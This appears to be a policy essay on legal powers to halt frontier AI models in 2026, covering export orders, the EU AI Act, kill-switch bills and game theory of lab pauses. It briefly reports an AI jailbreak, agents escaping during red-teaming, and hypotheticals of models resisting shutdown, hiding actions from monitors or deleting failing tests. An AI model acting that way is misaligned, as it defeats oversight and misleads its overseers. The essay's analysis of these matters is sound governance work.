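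Section 3(c) of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), rules out reading any of this as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A company that ignores the voluntary arrangement therefore breaks no rule in the order.

This disclaimer covers only what section 3 authorises, so it is not a promise to refrain from what Commerce did on 12 June. Section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws, and Lutnick relied on export law. The executive order did not forbid his letter, though, as Perez notes, it also supplied no legal basis for it.

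Officials nonetheless complained to Axios that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the order. The complaint is hard to defend if it was about the release on 9 June. Agencies had until 1 August to design the test and the voluntary arrangement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), so Anthropic had no finished process to join. The complaint makes more sense if officials meant that Anthropic should have cooperated once they raised an alarm.

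### The request to OpenAI

While Fable 5 was offline, the government asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, in stages. The request came out of talks with the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during a preview period.

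| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Licence requirement | Request |
| Timing | Three days after release | Before release |
| Stated penalty for refusing | Criminal and civil | None |
| First customers allowed | Selected American organisations, for Mythos 5 only, on 26 June | A short list of partners, on 26 June |
| General release or return | 1 July, for Fable 5 | About 9 July |

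OpenAI complied with the request "under protest", in Perez's words. It presented the limited release as a short-term step towards wider availability while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for future models.

In this case the government needed OpenAI's consent, which the company could lawfully have refused. Perez traces the government's leverage to voluntary testing agreements that began in 2024. Anthropic's models had also been unavailable for nearly two weeks when Altman told his staff, so OpenAI could see what refusing might lead to. After the Anthropic letter, a person familiar with the matter had told Axios that "Companies will not screw with the White House." Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much that fear influenced its decision, since the company also had its own reasons to be careful with a strong hacking model.

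### Were officials choosing the customers?

In July CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that the administration was now dictating which companies could use the latest frontier models. One of them said that Gold Eagle, a new government programme that works with private companies to find and fix software flaws, would put the White House in charge of approving access. A White House official denied this, saying that all engagement was voluntary and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

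The denial doesn't fit what happened in June. An annex to Lutnick's letter of 26 June listed organisations that could receive Mythos 5 without a licence, and everyone else abroad still needed one. OpenAI confirmed that it had shared the names of its first GPT-5.6 partners with the government, and Altman went further in his message, describing approval of each customer.

The evidence is weaker for July onwards. The claim that officials would have to explicitly approve the partners for every future release rests on CNBC's anonymous sources, and the general release of GPT-5.6 shows that the June restrictions were temporary. The official's statement may also be correct about the law, because the executive order gives nobody the right to approve customers. But a developer may still let officials choose its customers if it expects an export-control letter for picking the wrong ones.

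### Could the order have been a punishment?

The administration had already punished Anthropic once. The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Claude for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted to bar use in autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When talks failed, the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. In February the Pentagon also designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label it had never applied to an American business. The designation barred defence contractors from using Claude on Pentagon contracts, and Anthropic challenged it in court.

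With that history, an unexplained order against the same company invites suspicion. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had not published the order, its reasons or its legal basis, and that it was unclear why only Anthropic had received one. The public could read the letter only because Bloomberg obtained a copy. Some officials' remarks added to the suspicion. One told Axios "They screwed us", and a source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that the dispute might come down to an "attitude fix".

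There is also evidence that the security concern was sincere. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to the earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Anthropic says it ended that company's access when asked. A White House official denied that the Pentagon dispute had anything to do with the June order, and the request to OpenAI shows that officials were worried about at least one other developer's model.

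Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, raised the possibility of political retribution on the first night but also held Anthropic partly responsible. In April the company had announced that Mythos was too dangerous to release publicly. Officials who believed this claim had some reason to be alarmed when someone bypassed the safeguards on a version of the model.

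This evidence does not establish that the order was retaliation. But the objection to the power doesn't depend on the motive, because an honest official and a vindictive one could have sent Anthropic the same letter. Without stated reasons, the company doesn't know what it must fix, a court has little to review, and other developers can't tell whether to improve their safeguards or their relations with the White House. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londono, 2026) argues that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and puts protected speech at risk.

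A supplier with rival models, such as Amazon, could exploit such a power too. There is no evidence that Amazon or the other companies that called officials wanted to hurt Anthropic. Still, Amazon only had to get the government's attention to set off a halt, and did not have to break a contract or suspend an account.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but said it should do so through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In July, members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act.

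### The case for acting on uncertain evidence

When officials learn of a possible hole in a dangerous model's safeguards, waiting for certainty leaves it open. If attackers use the model to find a flaw in a bank's software, they will still know about the flaw after the model is switched off. A mistaken shutdown is expensive, but the company can reverse it.

Suppose, for illustration, that officials see a 5% chance that the jailbreak gives the public Mythos-level hacking skills, and think the resulting attacks would do 100 times as much harm as a few weeks without the model. The expected harm from leaving the model available is then five times the harm from stopping it, so they should stop it even though the jailbreak probably doesn't give the public those skills. If later tests lower their estimate to 0.5%, the expected harm falls to half the harm from stopping the model, and they should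 let it return.

Even Mowshowitz, who thought the jailbreak claim was nonsense, wanted the White House to be able to demand a takedown in an emergency and to get some deference when it did. He also thought Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when asked and argued afterwards. He accepted that, in general, a safeguard can fail badly without causing harm the first time, so a trivial demonstration does not prove that the weakness is minor. But he proposed a test that could have settled the matter, using real software with an exploitable flaw that Mythos had found and Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. The test would check whether someone using Amazon's technique on Fable 5 did any better than people using the other two models.

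Urgency also explains the order against Fable 5 better than the one against Mythos 5. The reported hole was in Fable's safeguards, while Mythos 5 was available to selected defenders, who lost a tool for finding flaws in their own systems. The ban on foreigners included allied governments. According to reports that Mowshowitz quotes, the British prime minister asked for an exemption for British nationals and companies, and officials refused. The order also shut out Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release.

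The government's case was strongest on the Friday evening, when officials had a report of a jailbreak and little time to check it. By 15 June, Anthropic's technical staff were meeting Commerce officials, and the company had already said that GPT-5.5 could do the same things, but Fable 5 stayed offline for another two weeks. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of a trusted, standard way to evaluate such risks and the lack of proportionate remedies. For example, officials could have ordered a three-day suspension of Fable 5 alone and published their reasons before extending it.

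## Which laws let a public authority order a halt?

The Commerce Department relied on export law in June 2026 because Congress has never passed a law on stopping AI systems. Few other legislatures have done much more. Perez surveyed forty instruments of AI governance from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven contain binding requirements on stopping a system. None of them fully specifies how to coordinate a halt, what to preserve or when the system may run again.

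A law can require that a system be stoppable without giving any authority the power to stop it. The EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, be able to interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". A company that installs the button satisfies this rule even if no official can order anyone to press it.

### Laws that governments have already adopted

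| | EU AI Act, Articles 93 and 101 | Frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois | China's generative AI measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can order a halt | The European Commission | Nobody | The internet regulator and other departments |
| What they can stop | Release and services in the EU | Nothing | Services offered to the public |
| Evidence needed | That the measure is "necessary and appropriate" | None applies | A serious breach, or refusal to correct one |
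| Speed | No fixed deadline | None applies | No fixed deadline |
| Appeal | EU courts | None applies | Administrative review or the courts |
| Penalty | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines, but only for breaking other duties | Set mostly by other laws, such as those on data |
| Territory | The EU market | None applies | Mainland China |

New York's law, the RAISE Act, does not take effect until January 2027.

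#### What an EU "request" means

Article 93 lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, "request" that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. A restriction could limit who can buy access. A withdrawal stops a product from reaching new customers, while a recall takes it out of use for those who already have it. The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, not for the models inside them, so some of the details for models are unsettled. Recalling a model that customers use over the internet would presumably mean cutting off their access.

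A provider that refuses a request under Article 93 risks a fine under Article 101, whereas OpenAI could lawfully have refused the White House's request over GPT-5.6. For a company with an annual worldwide turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A company that kept refusing could leave its model on sale during all of this, so the Commission still needs the company to comply.

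The Act oddly sets a looser evidence standard for withdrawing or recalling a model than for other measures to reduce a systemic risk. Before requesting those other measures, the Commission must have evaluated the model and found a "serious and substantiated concern". A request for withdrawal or recall need only be necessary and appropriate, although general EU law also requires any measure to be proportionate. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, so there is little practice to show how it interprets these conditions. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* also criticises the Act for not specifying how much a developer must reduce a risk.

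The Commission's power under Article 93 probably does not cover unreleased models, so the Commission could not use it to stop a training run whose result it feared. Restriction, withdrawal and recall all apply to a product on the market, and Article 2 excludes research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market.

The Act is less clear about internal use. According to its preamble, the rules for models should not apply to purely internal processes if they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. This exception probably covers a developer that uses an unreleased model only for research, but it might not cover one that relies on such a model to run or secure its public service.

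A company could also obey by leaving the European market and nothing more. Its model would go on running in California.

#### American states that require disclosure

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's AI law lets a regulator halt a release, according to Just Security. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) lists a civil penalty that the attorney general can enforce, but no power to stop a model. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the laws of Illinois and New York as similar. Perez also concludes that state AI statutes in general, which include Illinois's SB 315, don't let a regulator halt a release.

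SB 53 makes some voluntary promises enforceable. A large developer that violates its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If the developer promised in that framework to pause training at a certain level of danger and doesn't, the attorney general can sue. But the developer can remove the promise first, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

State officials can also use laws that weren't written for AI. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Courts can generally order a company to stop breaking the law. But a lawsuit usually starts after the harm, and it can take years unless a judge grants an early injunction.

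#### China's filing rules

Under China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, a company that wants to offer the public a service capable of influencing opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, officials examine a chatbot before its launch, so the regulator can block it by withholding approval.

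After a service launches, Chinese officials can order its provider to correct a breach. If the provider refuses, or the breach is serious, they can order it to suspend the service. They can also have a foreign service blocked within China if it breaks the rules.

This is a stronger power over release than any in the American state laws, but it has a different purpose. The tests concentrate on forbidden political content, discrimination and the like, and a model that is very good at hacking could pass them. The measures also exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. They don't let the regulator halt training or internal use, and a suspension would not recall weights that a developer such as DeepSeek had already published.

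### The AI Kill Switch Act

Three proposals from 2026 would create an emergency power: a bill in Congress, a report by a California state agency and a letter from Anthropic.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | California's November report | Anthropic's October letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who orders the halt | The secretary of homeland security | State officials | A court, if the attorney general asks |
| What they can stop | Running models and customers' access; training is unclear | A dangerous model | Release, internal use or further development |
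| Evidence needed | An incident that has already happened | Strong evidence of imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control | An imminent risk of catastrophic harm |
| Speed | "As soon as practicable" after the order | Immediately | Once a judge agrees |
| Appeal | To the secretary, then a federal court; the order stays in force meanwhile | To a court, which could suspend the order | Presumably the usual appeals |
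| Penalty | Up to $20 million a day | Depends on legislation | Presumably contempt of court |
| Territory | Companies under US jurisdiction | Companies under California's jurisdiction | Companies under California's jurisdiction |

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the federal *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on 23 July. The draft would apply to a company only if the computing power used to develop its AI system is worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company must also offer the technology to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

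Such companies would have to keep the ability to stop a model from answering requests, cut off users and shut the model down. Homeland Security could order them to use it after any of these "covered incidents":

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
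- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss of control.

Only the second requires harm. Read literally, the last could cover a coding agent that quietly deletes a failing test to make its work look finished. The action must be proportionate to the incident, which is the main protection against an absurd order, so officials might slow a system down or disable one of its abilities before they turn it off.

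The company would carry out the order itself. Homeland Security would get no access to the company's servers and no means of shutting the system down directly, according to Anadolu Agency. The company would have to preserve the weights and records, warn users where it could and confirm that it had complied, and officials would then check. It would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. The secretary would have five days to answer, and no reply would count as a refusal. The company would have 60 days from the order to challenge it in the federal appeals court in Washington.

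The top fine of $20 million a day would hurt companies with lower revenue much more. A company that only just passes the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its model, so the fine would be roughly fifteen times what it made. A company that earned $36.5 billion a year, or $100 million a day, could defy the order and keep four fifths of its revenue. The bill also lets the attorney general sue, and a company that ignored a court's injunction would face much more serious consequences.

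#### Would it cover an unreleased model under internal test?

The sponsors' press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), claims that the bill addresses the problems caused by the Hugging Face break-in and Claude Fable 5. The bill's text supports both parts of that claim only rather weakly.

The break-in involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced model that OpenAI had not released. The $100 million threshold can cover both, because it applies to released and unreleased systems alike. The revenue threshold is harder to apply, because it requires a company to have offered "such technology" to others and earned the required revenue from it the year before. If "such technology" means the particular model, no unreleased model can qualify, and neither can any model that first went on sale this year.

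That reading would give the bill little effect, since developers replace their leading models within months. A more sensible reading is that a company qualifies through what it already sells. Its duties would then apply to any "covered technology of such covered entity", a phrase in the bill's list of required abilities, which could include a model that only its own staff can use. A court could accept either reading.

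The second obstacle is harder to overcome. An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming is a deliberate search for a system's flaws, and OpenAI's agents were in the middle of such a test. Lieu could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. I think that is a fair argument about red-teaming, but OpenAI could still say the whole episode was "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define.

 

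Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) draws attention to the same two gaps.

An escape from an ordinary training run, like OpenAI's in September, would qualify more clearly, because training is not obviously a test. So would a model that hid its actions while writing code for the developer's staff. The list of actions that officials may order does not mention training, but it is not exhaustive, and shutting down a technology could include ending the run that produces it. However, an incident must already have occurred, so Homeland Security could not stop a run merely because evaluators expected the finished model to be dangerous.

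The same condition rules out an order against Fable 5. Amazon's researchers got past the model's safeguards, but the model had not resisted a shutdown, hidden anything from its monitors or caused the required damage. Under the bill, officials would consider requiring companies to act on "a credible risk" of an incident. That requirement might have covered the jailbreak if it threatened damage on that scale, but a credible risk alone would not let the secretary give an order.

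Homeland Security could fix some of this without Congress, since the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and technology every year. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the department's cybersecurity agency would also decide which incidents count. The draft does not give the agency that task, so changing the exclusion for testing would probably require an amendment.

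### Would a shutdown order work in an emergency?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, said in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. July's events support his view. OpenAI took four days to discover that the agents were its own, and until then Homeland Security would not have known which company to order to halt them. The bill would also give a company 15 days to report an incident, by which time an attack could be long over.

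The sponsors' supporters have a good answer to part of this objection. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, argues that no law guarantees that the largest developers can shut a system down. A duty to keep that ability would help in an emergency even if the company acted before any official contacted it. Thierer's point about speed applies mainly to the government's order, which is more useful when a company knows about a problem and won't act.

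Thierer also fears "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's minimum and stop competing to do better. That could happen, but there is currently no legal minimum for shutting a model down, and the developers' own arrangements failed several times in 2026.

His argument about innovation relies on a comparison with drones. He blames years of approvals and paperwork for America's weak commercial drone industry, while China took a more permissive approach and came to dominate the market. The comparison is loose, because the bill would not require approval before a release. The required ability would also add little burden for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, since Anthropic took Fable 5 offline within hours without any such law. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, argues that customers will trust a system more if its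 developer can stop it, and says that "Brakes are the reason cars go fast", but neither man offers figures.

A wrongful order would do more harm, and the critics have a stronger case here. Thierer calls a mandatory kill switch over a communications technology "extraordinarily dangerous" if officials abuse it, and raises the constitutional right to free speech. Congress abandoned a similar proposal for the internet in 2010, partly because of such fears. The AI bill has some protections that Anthropic lacked in June, including a requirement to tie an order to a stated kind of incident, a report to Congress and access to a named court. But it sets no expiry date for orders and no test for when a model may return. It also leaves export law unchanged, so a future commerce secretary could bypass the new procedure by sending another letter like Lutnick's.

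Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) reports that the draft bill is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. The concerns Reason reports that the bill is a "knee-jerk reaction" to the break-in are therefore wrong about the drafting.

### Other bills in Congress

Senator John Kennedy tried to fast-track a different bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, on 16 September. It would have required a kill switch in advanced models but left the decision to use it with the companies rather than a public authority. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Senator Rand Paul blocked it and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The House bill's thresholds would exclude most such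 software.

The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would clearly let an official halt training before an incident, unlike Lieu's bill. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobedience. In September a bipartisan group of senators was also discussing a power to block the release of unsafe models, with companies able to challenge such a decision in federal court.

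None of these had become law by early December. Lieu wants his bill passed before the current Congress ends in January, when unfinished bills lapse. If he fails, he will be better placed to try again, because Democrats won both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*) and he will hold the party's fourth-highest post in the House. President Trump, who dismissed the fear of an AI takeover as a "hoax", could still veto any bill that Congress passes.

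### California and the order of events

California came close to having a shutdown law in 2024. Before training a large model, a developer would have needed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" under SB 1047, according to the text on LegiPlex. The clause did not let an official order a shutdown. Its definition of a full shutdown included training, which makes it broader on this point than Lieu's bill. A California State Assembly analysis lists the shutdown requirement alongside safety protocols, risk assessments and outside audits.

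Critics argued that the clause would discourage developers from publishing weights, because they could no longer shut a model down once its weights were public. The final text partly met this objection by limiting the duty to models the developer still controlled. Newsom vetoed the bill anyway. In September 2026, after the summer's break-ins, he ordered state agencies to find a way to require a kill switch.

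The result was *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report by California's Government Operations Agency dated 16 November. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* summarises its terms. A shutdown order would take effect at once, and the developer could then ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The state's emergency office would investigate afterwards. Perez finds that existing instruments neglect the return to service, which these last provisions address.

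CalMatters adds that the power would apply when a company refuses to contain its own system. The report also recommends shortening the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, so officials would learn of a danger while a halt might still help. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state could also cap the use of AI to design successor systems. Such a cap could restrict a developer's internal work even when there is no emergency.

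#### Anthropic's alternative

*Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a letter Anthropic sent to Newsom on 15 October. Under its proposal, independent evaluators would report dangers to the attorney general, who could ask a court to pause a model. The court could stop the model's release, its use inside the company or further work on it. OpenAI's letter of 20 October supported shutdown controls and auditors inside the companies, but not court orders against risky models.

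News reports disagree about whether Anthropic opposes requiring kill switches. CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI models*, an early Reuters story, says it does. Rozen's later version for Reuters no longer says this and reports a warning that such requirements could give officials a false sense of security. The later version is more likely to be right. Infobae's *Anthropic pidió a California que los tribunales puedan suspender modelos de IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic wants every frontier company to be able to stop its models quickly, including those it uses internally, but thinks withdrawing a whole model makes sense only in extreme situations. Anthropic would rather disable one agent or cut off one customer where that is enough.

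The two plans differ mainly in whether the model keeps running while a judge decides. If a ruling takes 24 hours, the model is off for that day under California's plan and stays on under Anthropic's. A day could be enough for an attack or for someone to copy the weights if the danger is real, but a shutdown ordered by mistake deprives every customer of a day's service. Anthropic's plan makes the state produce evidence first, which is understandable from a company that had lost two models to an unexplained order. Judges can act within hours in an emergency, so the difference may be small in practice if the attorney general already has the evaluators' evidence.

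California's recommendations need legislation, and lawmakers can introduce bills from 7 December. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly with them to put "real shutdown authority into law". But a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, could interfere. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A state power to order a shutdown might survive that wording, but officials could lose the audits and reports that would help them decide when to use it. On 19 November Trahan proposed a version that would keep state laws more protective than the federal one, though she had not yet published the text.

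## Can one lab's halt stop its rivals?

A lab can halt its own training run, but it can't give orders to a rival's engineers, shut down the rival's data centres or delete its weights. Google is a partial exception because it rents chips to OpenAI and Anthropic, which gives it some power over them, but only as their supplier. A lab without such power has to make its rivals want to stop or persuade a government to force them to.

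The 1,200 employees who called for a capacity to pace AI in July 2026 said "intense competitive pressure" kept any lab from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma. That is correct only if a lab gains by continuing after its rivals stop, and some labs may not.

### A game with two labs

Suppose labs A and B must each decide whether to stop. Each number measures how good an outcome is for A, counting both its profits and any danger it shares with everyone else. B's numbers are the same with the roles reversed.

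| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 3 | 0 |
| A continues | 4 or 2 | 1 |

If continuing alone is worth 4, A does better by continuing, whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B stops, and 1 instead of 0 if B continues. The same is true for B, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both continue and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both stopped.

If continuing alone is worth only 2, perhaps because A fears its own next model, A prefers to stop once it is sure that B will, but still prefers to continue if B continues. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts.

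In a stag hunt, stopping can be A's better choice even if A isn't certain that B will stop. If B stops with probability p, stopping gives A an average payoff of 3p, while continuing gives it 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. Stopping is better when p is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, continuing gives A 4p + (1 − p), or 3p + 1, which is 1 more than it gets by stopping, however likely B is to stop.

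One lab's halt can stop a rival only in the stag hunt. There, if A stops first and B can see it, B does best by stopping too. In the prisoner's dilemma, B does best by continuing after A stops, which gives it a payoff of 4.

Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic dominate the frontier, which would make a two-player game fairly realistic. But Moonshot largely caught up with Claude Fable 5 within weeks of its return, and coordinating in a stag hunt is harder with more players. Suppose A has four rivals who decide independently and are equally likely to stop, and any one of them can spoil the halt by continuing. A needs a better than even chance that all four will stop, so each must be more than about 84% likely to do so.

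### Promising to stop if the other stops

Suppose each lab promises to stop if the other does. In the stag hunt, each lab wants to keep this promise, because once the other has stopped, it gets 3 by stopping and 2 by continuing. But if both labs continue, neither has broken its promise. One lab has to stop first, or both have to agree on a date to stop.

Halting first is risky because A may be wrong about B. B's managers might privately value sole leadership of the field at 4, in which case they will promise to follow but won't. B could also mean to keep its promise but restart because it suspects that A has secretly restarted. Verification deals with both problems. If A can see within days whether B has stopped, A risks only a few days' lead by halting first, and neither lab has to act on a rumour.

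In the prisoner's dilemma, verification only lets A find out that B has cheated. A can then restart and get 1 instead of 0, but B still has a reason to cheat. To remove it, the penalty for breaking the promise must exceed 1, so that B's payoff for continuing alone falls below the 3 it gets if both halt. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, the penalty must exceed 2.

The threat of restarting can itself deter cheating if the labs face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose a lab that cheats gets 4 once and then 1 in every later round, because the other lab never trusts it again. A lab that keeps its promise gets 3 every time. A lab then gains nothing by cheating as long as each round counts at least a third as much as the one before it. But this assumes the cheated lab can still catch up in later rounds. If AI systems come to do most of the work of building their successors, a few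 months of secret progress might decide the race, and the threat of restarting would no longer deter cheating.

### How a lab can change a rival's choice

Amodei prefers to influence rivals by example, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz adds that recruits may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give rivals a false idea of what attracts staff.

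One lab's example has worked for measures less demanding than a halt. When Anthropic promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside the company, Altman made the same promise that day. When Anthropic announced a six-week training delay on 30 November, UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within hours with an essay but no matching delay. A rival can admit evaluators and keep training, but if it copies a delay, it gives up the lead it could gain while the first lab waits.

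Publishing evidence of danger can lower a rival's estimate of what it would gain by continuing. If the estimate falls from 4 to 2, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. Amodei tried something like this after the Hugging Face break-in, when he urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it. But the rival may decide instead that the first lab was careless. It may also learn from the evidence what is possible. When Anthropic disclosed in April that Mythos could find security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, competitors learned that such a model could be built. The disclosure didn't lead any of them to stop, though according to Axios it prompted the Trump administration to act as a gatekeeper.

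Evidence of a large danger may also give a lab less reason to halt alone than one would expect. If B's model could harm everybody, A suffers the harm whether or not it has stopped its own. The evidence then makes it more valuable for both to stop, but no safer for one to stop alone.

A lab can also withhold its models, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do from accounts they suspect of distillation. This has little effect on a rival that does its own research or can learn from another lab's models. In September, Musk suggested a milder version. He thought research was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would protect the public from misuse for a while, but every lab could still use its best model to build a better one.

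Lobbying for a law is slower, but a law can penalize companies that continue while others halt, which is what the prisoner's dilemma requires. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes Amodei as calling regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective way to pace AI, because it also covers those that won't cooperate. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* proposes strict liability for the most dangerous kinds of system, which would make developers pay for harm even if they had taken care. A company that expected to pay would have less to gain from continuing while its rivals halted.

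Amodei proposed in November that the law either cap the computing power that companies use to make models more capable, or forbid them to train and deploy models past a certain level without matching safeguards. He prefers the second. UA.News points out that he leaves the regulator to decide which companies are close enough to the frontier for the rules to apply. That choice would determine whether start-ups and developers of open models have to comply. Critics suspect that Anthropic would benefit if they did, and they gained an argument in October, when a draft bill that the company had been promoting in Congress leaked. The American Conservative argues that heavy rules would strangle new companies while established ones could afford them. That is a fair worry about paperwork that costs every company the same, but it applies less to a rule that binds only the companies with the most capable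 models.

### Promises that depend on competitors

OpenAI and Anthropic have both made safety commitments that depend partly on what their competitors do. The oldest example is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, and it concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI writes, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

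Keeping this promise would give the leading project one less competitor and so less reason to hurry, but it would not halt that project. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* gives much the same purpose, which is to advance safety instead of racing in the late stages of AGI development. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is close enough and careful enough for the promise to apply, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements.

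OpenAI may also have abandoned the promise. Euronews (2026) reported in April that the company's new statement of principles no longer included it, although the charter on its website still did in June. Altman also wrote in April that the answer to AGI's "ring of power" was to share the technology broadly so that nobody held the ring, which is hard to reconcile with helping one project finish first.

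The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, allows the company to loosen its safeguards if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that real-world risks have changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so this clause may change or be removed.

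The reasoning behind it is sound for some kinds of misuse. If anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's model, OpenAI protects few people by refusing to give the same help. The reasoning is much weaker for a model that might escape its developer's control, because a second such model adds to the danger.

Anthropic once plainly promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made a pause depend on the company's position relative to its competitors. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes an essay in which the company argued that a slowdown might increase the danger to everybody if the most reckless developers used it to close the gap.

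In the same essay, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause for a time once it could verify that its closest rivals were doing so too. This is a weaker version of the conditional promise from the two-lab game, because Anthropic said only what it expected to do.

The objection to all of these conditions is that every lab could adopt them and nobody would have to stop:

| Condition for holding back | How every lab could still carry on |
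|---|---|
| A more careful rival is close to AGI | Each lab thinks it is the careful one |
| No rival has released a high-risk system without safeguards | One careless company releases one |
| The lab has a significant lead | The race is close |
| The other labs have verifiably stopped | Each waits for the others |

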